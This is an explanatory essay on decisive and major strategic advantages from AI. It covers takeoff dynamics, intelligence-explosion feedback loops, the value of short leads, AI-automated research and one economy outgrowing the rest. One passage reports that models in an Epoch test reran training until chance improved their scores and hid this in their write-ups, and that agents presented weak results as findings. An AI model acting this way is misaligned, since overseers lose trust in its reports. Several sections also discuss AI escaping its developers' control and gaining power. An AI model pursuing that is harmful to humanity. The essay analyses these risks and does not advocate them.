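# Decisive and major strategic advantages from AI: what could create them and how they could lead to catastrophe

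## What are decisive and major strategic advantages, and what could enable them?

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead over everyone else large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The bar for a major strategic advantage (MSA) is lower. Its holder needs only enough power to cause a global catastrophe, whether or not the holder gains anything by it. Both terms come from writing on artificial intelligence about what might happen if a government, a company, a handful of people or an AI system got far ahead of the rest. Several American companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list what a country might attempt if it alone had such systems: new kinds of weapon, devastating cyberattacks and covert influence over foreign politics. They think it is "not at all clear" that a DSA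 is possible, but they worry that rivals might go to war over the mere prospect of one.

### Bostrom's definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA) in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used it to mean a level of technological and other advantages high enough for "complete world domination". According to *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading group guide to the book, Bostrom treats whether one project will attain a DSA separately from whether it will then use the DSA to form a "singleton".

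*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A dictatorship could meet this definition, but so could a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of independent states may be unable to solve. The danger is that a bad singleton would have no other states to put pressure on it. Today, a badly run state loses ground to its competitors, its people emigrate, and the example of better-run countries encourages reform.

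A DSA is relative to what others have. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough now. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very advanced AI system could give a DSA over rivals who have only today's AI, but not over rivals who are slightly behind. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* applies this to the United States and China, arguing that supremacy depends on the size of the gap between them and that there is no threshold that would give supremacy to the country that reached it a week earlier.

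Patell and Guest use a newer definition, which adds duration. They define a DSA as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. By this definition, even a very large lead is not decisive if it is bound to end in a few years.

### Why Sotala added a second term

If an AI system launched an attack that destroyed both civilisation and itself, nobody would dominate the world afterwards, so by Bostrom's definition nobody would have had a DSA. The AI would still have been dangerous, and Kaj Sotala gave this as his reason for a weaker term, major strategic advantage (MSA), which he develops in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019). *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), a summary he published ahead of the chapter, defines an MSA as advantages great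 enough to "pose a catastrophic risk to human society". By this he means a danger of serious harm to people around the world, with at least ten million deaths.

Another of his reasons concerns timing. An AI that was sure of eventually reaching a DSA would have no reason to act earlier. But if two AI systems could each eventually reach one, every month of preparation raises the chance that the other moves first. Each then does best to act when its odds are highest, even if those odds are poor. The likely result is a failed takeover, which in Sotala's example kills hundreds of millions of people. Such a disaster could also weaken the institutions that would have to contain the next one.

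The threshold for a major strategic advantage (MSA) is not very high by the standards of the past eighty years. Sotala remarks that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. Some states therefore already have an MSA, and AI might change who else could have one.

### Actors and takeoff

The actor who holds the advantage could be a state or a bloc of states, a company, a small group such as a few executives or officers, or one or more AI systems. Those who control a system may be a small fraction of those who build it, as when thousands of people work on a project but five make the decisions. Control can also be spread widely. Grace notes that the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because they work for different owners. She thinks this is the usual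 outcome for new technologies.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. A "takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) distinguishes a hard takeoff, which is swift and ruptures history, from a soft one, which is slower and incremental. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* (Pimpale) gives rough durations: hours to weeks for a fast takeoff and months to years for a slow one. Pimpale expects a slow takeoff at best if progress continues along the lines of present language models, because they need lengthy training.

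The speed of takeoff affects whether one project can get far ahead of the others. Leading projects in the past have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to Grace's summary of Bostrom. That lead is ample if takeoff lasts two weeks. If takeoff lasts several years, a number of projects will probably be taking off at the same time, possibly with none far ahead. A slow takeoff could still produce a DSA if progress accelerates throughout, because a project that started just behind the leader could be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

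Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's guide, points out that inventions have historically spread. A small group with a better technique still does less research than the rest of the world combined, so others overtake it. Before that happens, the group usually sells or leases the technique, because it is worth more at scale. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he found conceivable but unlikely. The budget is a 2014 figure, and a richer project would need a smaller multiple. Whatever the number, his general point is that anyone who expects a DSA from AI needs to explain why AI is unlike other technologies.

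### Sotala's enablers

Sotala's classification is the nearest thing there is to a standard list of such accounts. It has four main entries.

Individual takeoff is the case where one AI system pulls away from everybody else. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes three ways it could happen:

- In a hardware overhang, computers are already powerful enough to run a general intelligence and only the algorithm is missing. Once somebody finds it, thousands or millions of copies can run at once on cheap existing machines.
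- In a speed explosion, an AI designs faster hardware, runs on it, and so needs less time to design the next generation. Physical limits end the process eventually. Before that, the pace depends on how much of chip manufacturing still needs people.
- In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design smarter AI systems, which design smarter ones still.

These can feed one another, so they are better thought of as ingredients than as rival predictions.

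Collective takeoff is the case where many AI systems advance together and outgrow humanity as a group, though no single system outruns the others.

A crucial capability is a single ability that could let an AI do catastrophic damage without general superiority. Sotala discusses biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and allows for abilities that nobody has thought of. Because one such ability could be enough, an AI does not need to be ahead on every dimension of intelligence. This answers the common objection that "superintelligence" is a confused idea because intelligence has many dimensions. The level of ability needed depends on the defences it faces. For example, less skill in biological warfare would pose a major risk in a world with poor defences against disease.

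The last entry is a gradual shift of power, in which businesses and governments hand one function after another to AI because it is cheaper or better, until AI systems run much of society.

Sotala drew up the list for AI systems acting on their own, so his scheme also covers how an AI might gain its freedom, whether by escaping, by being released voluntarily, or by giving advice so good that nobody dares to overrule it. Later writers have applied the idea to people who use AI. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, for example, restates it as the thesis that someone could develop an AI technology that would give one of today's superpowers a DSA. For each route, Pimpale asks whether a country, an AI company or a lone individual could take it, what materials it needs, and how long the actor would need to keep control of the AI, since a rogue employee might have control for only a few hours.

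Most of these factors could also give an advantage to people who use AI. A state that controls the fastest-improving system benefits from its takeoff, and a terrorist group can use a crucial capability. But the obstacles differ. An AI system has to escape its developers' control, while a government has to keep its AI obedient and deal with other governments that may have nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear rival's ability to threaten retaliation.

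### A narrower test

Pimpale replaces "world domination" with a more definite criterion because it is hard to check. Under his definition, an actor has a DSA if it has the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop all other actors from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues its own development. He thinks such an actor will eventually dominate, even if takeoff is slow and its lead is small at first.

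The ability to halt rivals is a useful addition, since we can at least imagine evidence for or against it. The clause about will is more contentious. Bostrom deliberately separated having a DSA from being willing to use it. Pimpale answers that an option an actor would never take, even in retaliation, is hardly an advantage.

Pimpale also distinguishes public capabilities from covert ones. A public capability, such as nuclear weapons, still works after others learn of it, so its owner can often get its way by threat alone. Usually only states can hold one. A covert capability is worthless once rivals know about it. Pimpale's example is an AI company's secret drone swarm, which the state would confiscate or destroy if it found out. Companies and small groups can hold covert capabilities, and Pimpale expects these to do more harm because owners who can't make threats have to attack to get their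 way.

### Three cases

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* observes that experts and officials regularly compare this period with the arrival of superintelligence. Bostrom thought the monopoly could have produced a singleton. As Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* retells it, one option was for the United States to build up its arsenal, then threaten a nuclear attack and carry it out if necessary.

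Readers of Grace's guide disagreed about whether this would have worked. One argued that the United States could have hit Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, that it had strong air defences, and that it might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Both are guesses, but the second seems to fit the early years better, when the United States had few bombs and only aircraft to carry them.

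*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann favoured preventive war. Some senior officers did too, but according to Pimpale the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president after the monopoly had ended, said of such a war that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with two security researchers, attributes the restraint to ethical, political and normative concerns.

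The US nuclear monopoly was probably an MSA by its later years, once the arsenal and the war in which it was used could have killed ten million people. It is doubtful that it was a DSA in Bostrom's sense. It fails Pimpale's test because the United States lacked the will to act, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. But a Soviet planner in 1948 could not have relied much on that lack of will. Patell and Guest stress that governments change, and that the aims of the people in them can change too, especially as overwhelming power comes within reach. A test that includes the will to act is therefore more useful for classifying past cases than for deciding what a rival should prepare for.

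Pimpale imagines an engineered disease that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few who are immune. Any actor able to release it has an MSA. For a democratic state it is not a DSA on his test, because no such government would use a weapon that killed most of its own people. He allows that a terrorist group might accept those deaths, which would make the disease a DSA for that group. There is some reason to doubt this, because the test also requires the actor to keep developing technology, and a few survivors without factories, power stations or suppliers would struggle to do so. If the disease spared nobody, it would be an MSA but not a DSA on any of the definitions, as in Sotala's original case.

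A treaty could give an international laboratory, a "CERN for AI", exclusive control of advanced AI by forbidding all other advanced development and punishing countries that defect. Pimpale counts this as a DSA for the collective leadership of the countries that run the laboratory, even if there has been no fighting. It would be a DSA under Bostrom's definition too if the laboratory's AI were strong enough for world domination, and the laboratory would become a singleton if it then exercised supreme authority. The laboratory would also have an MSA, since its leaders could do catastrophic harm by misusing that much power.

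All of this depends on enforcement. Another participant in the discussion of Grace's guide observed that a country leaving a shared nuclear project has to build reactors and obtain fissile material, while a country leaving a shared AI project may need only some stolen thumb drives. If members could leave and rebuild in secret, the body would have no DSA, though it might still have an MSA if its systems were dangerous enough.

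### What people expect

Informed people disagree widely about whether anyone will ever be in such a position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published statements by experts and industry leaders into three camps. The paper comes from staff at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture.

Adherents of the *dominance doctrine* expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain a DSA. They reason that AI will speed up AI research, so the leader's margin will grow by itself. They also expect AI to speed up weapons development, which would let the leader disable its opponents easily. Some expect superintelligence as early as 2026 to 2029. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that a lead of only months could be decisive. The doctrine depends on the assumption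 that the system's builders can keep it under control.

Those who hold the *extinction doctrine* mostly agree about the pace and power of AI but reject that assumption. They expect the AI itself to gain the advantage, resulting in human extinction or permanent subjugation. Amadori and colleagues reproduce estimates of this risk ranging from 0%, from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, to over 95%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. The estimates don't all cover the same risk. The 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, includes deliberate misuse by people and states.

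The *replacement doctrine* is a looser family of views. Its adherents expect AI to take over some or most human work, with effects ranging from wonderful to very bad, but they do not expect it to let one actor prevail over all others or to end civilisation. Many, but not all, expect slow progress. Amadori and colleagues include essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman of OpenAI here, although both predict dramatic progress within a few years. Amodei is also a source for the dominance doctrine, because he has written that a temporary lead might become durable.

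The survey is a collection of quotations, so it cannot show how many experts hold each view, and it acknowledges that many people's views span its categories. It also has no obvious place for someone who expects an MSA without a DSA. Amadori and colleagues list bioweapons and cyberweapons under dominance, as things that would help the leader win. But someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away and expects no state ever to dominate the others could still believe that a small group with AI help will be able to make a pathogen that kills ten million people.

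## How could a short lead in AI become a large one?

In most industries, a company that is six months ahead makes some extra money until its competitors catch up. People who expect AI to create a decisive strategic advantage think a lead of that size could grow, because AI can help build better AI and the leader has the best AI for the job. Whether it would grow depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and on how much of that progress the leader can keep from everyone else.

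### Overhang, speed explosion and intelligence explosion

The three forms of individual takeoff that Sotala describes would widen a lead in different ways.

In a hardware overhang, the lead appears almost overnight, because the computers already exist and only the algorithm was missing. The lead is also fragile, since a rival who learns the algorithm already has the computers to run it. The original version of the scenario looks less likely than it did in 2016, since AI companies now use enormous numbers of chips as soon as they can get them. In a milder version, the machines that trained the first AI able to do research could then run a great many copies of it, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced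 AI, estimates that these copies would outnumber today's leading human AI researchers by orders of magnitude.

In a speed explosion, AI systems design the chips they run on. If they need two years to design chips that make them think twice as fast, the next design takes them one year and the one after that six months, so the whole series is over within four years. But only the thinking gets faster, so if it also takes a year to equip a factory for each new design, every generation takes at least a year. Sotala thinks, though, that machines may already be able to do much of the manufacturing by the time such AI exists.

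In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI is better and faster at designing AI than the last. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". This route to a large lead best suits a leading company that wants to keep its progress secret, because it could in principle develop several generations inside its own data centres.

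### Loops in software and chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides AI self-improvement into three loops by what the AI improves. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories and make more chips, starting from raw materials.

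| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate without the other loops | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | A factor of 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | About 65% | A factor of 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | A factor of 10⁵ using energy captured on Earth |

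Forethought estimates that the chance of acceleration rises to about 75% when software and chip technology work together, and to about 90% with all three feedback loops. It acknowledges that these are rough guesses, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

The fastest loop is thus the least certain to accelerate, but it is also the one a single company could most easily keep to itself. Forethought expects a software explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. An explosion that needed better chips would also involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that needed many more factories might favour countries with a strong industrial base and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states. So even if an intelligence explosion is very likely, it might not put any single project far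 ahead.

### The condition for a software explosion

If a company's AI software becomes twice as efficient, the company can use the same chips to run twice as many AI researchers, which improve the software further. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more effort.

Whether software progress speeds up or slows down depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles once. If *r* is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles software quality, which supplies more than twice as many AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

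In the simplest version of this model, each doubling of software takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6:

- At 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and the tenth takes about a third as long as the first.
- At 3.6, each doubling takes about 39% less time than the last.
- At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, so the fourth takes more than twenty times as long as the first.

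The range therefore includes both a near-vertical rise and one that fizzles out, so it probably doesn't justify much more confidence than Forethought's 50%.

The evidence comes from comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For example, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. But researchers also had more and more chips for their experiments in those years. The 1.2 figure is meant to cover only the thinking that goes into research, but nobody has observed a field in which the amount of thinking grew a thousandfold while the number of chips stayed the same.

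Progress would speed up when AI took over the research even if *r* were below 1. Only the later acceleration depends on *r*. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid software explosion slows after roughly a thousandfold improvement. An improvement that large could matter a great deal to a rival that had not yet automated its own research.

### Would scarce computing power stop it?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips, so a million extra researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting. If a project spends half its time thinking and writing code and the other half waiting for experiments, doing the thinking and coding infinitely fast would only double its speed.

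Forethought sees two serious obstacles to a software explosion. Experiments require computing power, which is limited, and each new generation of AI takes months to train. Forethought responds that better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the past. If a test needs half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many tests, and training runs can get shorter in the same way. Forethought concludes that both obstacles would slow progress but need not prevent an explosion.

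More efficient software helps most with small experiments. Some methods work in small models but fail in large ones, and a test at the largest scale uses most of the available chips no matter how efficient the software is. Better judgement about which experiments to run would help, so it matters a lot how good AI researchers' judgement is, and not only how many of them there are.

If chips are the main limit on AI progress, the size of a lead will depend mainly on how many chips each competitor has. A follower with more chips could overtake a leader with better ideas, and a leader would gain little by adding AI researchers.

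### What six months is worth

If AI capability doubles every year, a follower six months behind has systems weaker by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4. If progress runs ten times faster, capability doubles every 1.2 months, and the same six-month gap is five doublings, or a factor of 2⁵ = 32.

Leads of about this length exist today. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six to seven months earlier.

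How much a factor of 32 matters depends on what is doubling. Forethought measures progress in "effective compute", which counts more efficient software as if it were extra computing power. A step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or about ten doublings. A factor of 32 is five doublings, only about half of such a step. But effective compute for training has recently doubled about every three months, much faster than in the example. At ten times that pace, it would double twenty times in six months, growing about a millionfold. That is two such steps, comparable to the jump from GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent, to GPT-4.

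Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of months could be decisive. This is hard to believe unless AI progress becomes extremely fast, which he expects to happen as AI automates AI research. At that speed, a follower a few months behind would have much weaker systems.

Such a gap might not last. If software can improve by at most a factor of 10¹², a leader moving at this pace would reach the limit in about a year, and the follower would reach it six months later. To dominate permanently, the leader would have to use those six months to stop the follower or gain another advantage, such as more chips or weapons.

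### Kokotajlo's argument, and what he took back

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a DSA does not require a sudden explosion. He accepted Paul Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he saw at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a DSA.

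He starts with military history. He thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough if progress becomes 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months if it becomes 100 times faster.

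Kokotajlo argues that a leading project could extend its lead without doing more research than the rest of the world combined. The leader can use everything that others publish as well as its own secrets, while each rival has the same public ideas and fewer secrets. The leader therefore has more ideas to work with than any single rival, even though the others jointly discover more.

This only works if the leader can keep its research secret. Kokotajlo expects leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more frequent while research becomes 10 to 100 times faster, because the same sorts of people and institutions would still be keeping the secrets and stealing them. Much more progress would therefore happen between leaks. He notes that even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He admits that AI might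 make spying easier, and says he isn't confident about this step.

He also thinks a leader could afford not to sell its inventions. Investors already support AI companies that lose money for years, and he sees no reason for them to become a hundred times more impatient. As he recalls, Britain tried to hoard its early industrial technology and failed, but he thinks a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project would.

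If progress were 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a six-month lead would be like a lead of 5 to 50 years then, not 15 to 150 as he writes. Six months would therefore reach his thirty-year mark only if progress were at least sixty times faster.

A few months later, Kokotajlo reviewed his own post and found a bigger mistake. He withdrew his argument that the leader had a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for several years, because he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If everybody innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay one year ahead.

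He explains this with two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. The same is true of projects that each rely on their own discoveries. Published research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the front car's acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. He concluded that if most progress is public, holding a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

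The size of the gap in the worked example depends on the same distinction. If each project speeds up only when its own AI becomes good enough, the leader speeds up six months before the follower and opens a gap of 32. If a public advance speeds up both on the same day, the gap stays at 1.4, and the lead in time falls from six months to about eighteen days.

Kokotajlo kept the rest of the argument. He still thought that a lead of four months to three years would be enough, and that such leads are fairly common. He also thought that slow leaks would help the leader, though he was unsure whether they would help enough. He suggested that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a DSA. This suggestion is perhaps the most useful result of the exchange, because it shifts the question from how far ahead the leader is to how much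 of the world's progress the leader makes.

### One step behind

Even a large ratio between two systems does not guarantee military dominance. *Against racing to AGI* makes this objection by imagining AI progress as a series of capability levels. There may be no level that gives a DSA over everyone on a lower one, though people who favour racing seem to assume there is. An actor with AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, who would have nearly the same weapons, defences and advice.

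If each level is one doubling and capability doubles every year, a fifteen-level gap is a lead of fifteen years, which no AI project has. At ten times that speed, the same gap is a lead of eighteen months, and at a hundred times, less than two months. The objection is therefore very strong if one expects progress to continue at an ordinary pace, but much weaker if one expects an intelligence explosion. Fifteen levels is only an illustration. Nobody knows how big a gap would be enough, and the answer probably depends on what the rival has besides AI, especially nuclear weapons.

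The paper gives several reasons to doubt that large gaps will open. Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. The paper acknowledges that better algorithms might avoid diminishing returns if each generation of AI could find still better ones. But a follower can also train its model on the outputs of the leader's model. A rival state could steal the leader's model, which AI companies can't yet prevent, or halt the leader's work by sabotage or military attack.

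The paper's answer to the intelligence explosion is that a state or company has a DSA only while it controls its AI, and very fast, hurried development makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason for a government not to count on winning, but it is less reassuring for everyone else, because an AI system that escaped control might then have the advantage itself.

### How much AI research can AI do?

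All of these arguments assume that AI will do most AI research, and the evidence for this from 2026 is mixed. AI companies say it already does a great deal. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that its model Claude could handle the incremental work between major breakthroughs, and that humans accounted for only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Anthropic added that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". OpenAI's researchers use its model GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments, and model output per researcher has more than doubled with it.

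Figures like these are a poor measure of how fast research is moving, since a model can produce twice as much output without research going twice as fast. They are also a poor measure of whether a developer's lead is growing, because if its rivals have similar tools, their engineers also write more code and the lead stays the same.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic and tried to measure directly how fast AI capabilities are advancing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that they are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from continuing. Outsiders can't check much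 of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She adds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

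A doubling of speed would not by itself make short leads decisive. In the worked example, it raises the value of a six-month lead from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2, or to between 1.6 and 2.8 across METR's range. On a cautious reading, leads at the frontier are worth somewhat more than they were a year ago. The speed-up may itself be growing, which would be alarming.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI can invent something new. Epoch asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to devise a new method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

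By a generous estimate, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training and excluded gains outside the task's scope. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and they disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups. Newer models that already knew of the human method still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest with a partial reimplementation, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several failed experiments.

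This result has mixed implications for the size of leads. When the important ideas come from people who publish them, most progress helps followers as well as the leader. But knowing an idea was not enough to make it work, so a follower that relied on AI to copy published methods might catch up more slowly than expected. The result comes from a single task, which can't settle either point.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra credits for GPUs and full web access. The human researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work.

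The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers received clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested reasonable hypotheses on tiny or artificial datasets and reported the weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budgets. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats when they needed a new approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. The test covered only two papers, and its results might be biased because the graders knew that an AI had written them. However, the failures seem too basic for bias to explain.

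If these results hold more widely, a leader with more AI labour can turn ideas into working systems faster, but still needs people to choose the ideas. Its lead then depends partly on a limited number of researchers, whom rivals can hire. This would change quickly if models developed better judgement, and both studies mainly tested models that are no longer the latest.

Later tests show the same weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models in a November study to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models do much better when they can use a score to check whether they are improving. Kirgis and colleagues cite several tasks with such scores on which agents have beaten human experts, such as making small language models more efficient to train.

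The AI company Prime Intellect also found that none of its agents produced a fundamentally new method when working without the internet. But it was most struck by how much the models differed in choosing experiments, carrying them out and interpreting noisy results. If better models are also much better researchers, a company with a strong unreleased model will gain more from automating its research than rivals with a weaker one.

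## Could one economy outgrow the rest of the world?

A country with the best AI might be able to dominate the world without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. If its economy grew fast enough for long enough, the rest of the world would produce only a tiny share of world output, and the country would have a decisive strategic advantage. Tom Davidson makes this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). His conclusions are tentative, and he does not address whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

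### Why growth might accelerate

Today, production requires both machines and workers. An office with twice as many computers and the same staff doesn't do twice the work, so growth in rich countries has depended on technology that makes each worker more productive. That technology has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work out what would change if machines could do everything that workers do. In the simplest case, output is

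Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B measure how productive each is. An economy can turn its output into more machines, but not into more workers. Once machines can build machines, K feeds its own growth and L hardly matters. If A stays the same, the economy grows at a fast but steady rate. If A rises because technology keeps improving, growth itself speeds up, and the robots might double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* goes further: the 2024 paper contains a proof that, once machines do enough of both production and research, output in the model reaches infinity in a finite time.

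Natural resources could prevent this. Trammell and Korinek model an economy in which land and other inputs in fixed supply earn 5% of all income and technology improves at a constant rate. Full automation makes growth more than ten times faster, but the new rate is steady. They don't expect a hard limit on growth soon, since humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. But whether growth accelerates matters a lot to Davidson's argument, because only accelerating growth keeps widening the gap between two countries that have both automated.

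Automating AI research could supply the acceleration. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model two feedback loops: better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Most such models make the doubtful assumption that any number of researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers help only as far as the work can be split into separate tasks. Epoch still thinks an explosion is likely eventually.

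### What acceleration does to a gap

If two economies both grow at 3% a year, the larger one keeps the same share of their combined output forever. Davidson illustrates the alternative with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Take two economies with outputs of 60 and 40, and let k be 1/1800:

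| Year | Leader's output | Leader's annual growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's annual growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3.3% | 40 | 2.2% | 60% |
| 20 | 180 | 10% | 72 | 4% | 71% |
| 29 | 1,800 | 100% | 112.5 | 6.3% | 94% |

The follower starts and stays fifteen years behind the leader, like the second car in Kokotajlo's analogy. But as growth speeds up, that fifteen-year lag means a larger and larger gap in output.

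In the equation, the leader's output becomes infinite in year 30, which can't happen in a real economy. The equation is a simplification that might describe some decades of acceleration, but it breaks down well before then. The breakdown matters because so much of the change comes at the end. The leader passes 99% only about eight weeks before year 30, and by then its output would be doubling every four weeks.

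Davidson also gives a more modest calculation, in which output stays finite. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both economies speed up until output doubles every two years, and the rival is still 14 years behind, the leader is seven doublings ahead. Its economy is then 128 times as large as its rival's and produces more than 99% of their combined output. Davidson thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks, so he doesn't consider two years a demanding assumption.

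### Trade and supply chains

Both calculations leave out trade between countries. A group of countries that trade freely grows more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with the rest of the world, the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson accepts this objection and concludes that the leader must start with more than half of world output. If a country has less than half, its threat to stop trading is weak, because it would fall behind the others.

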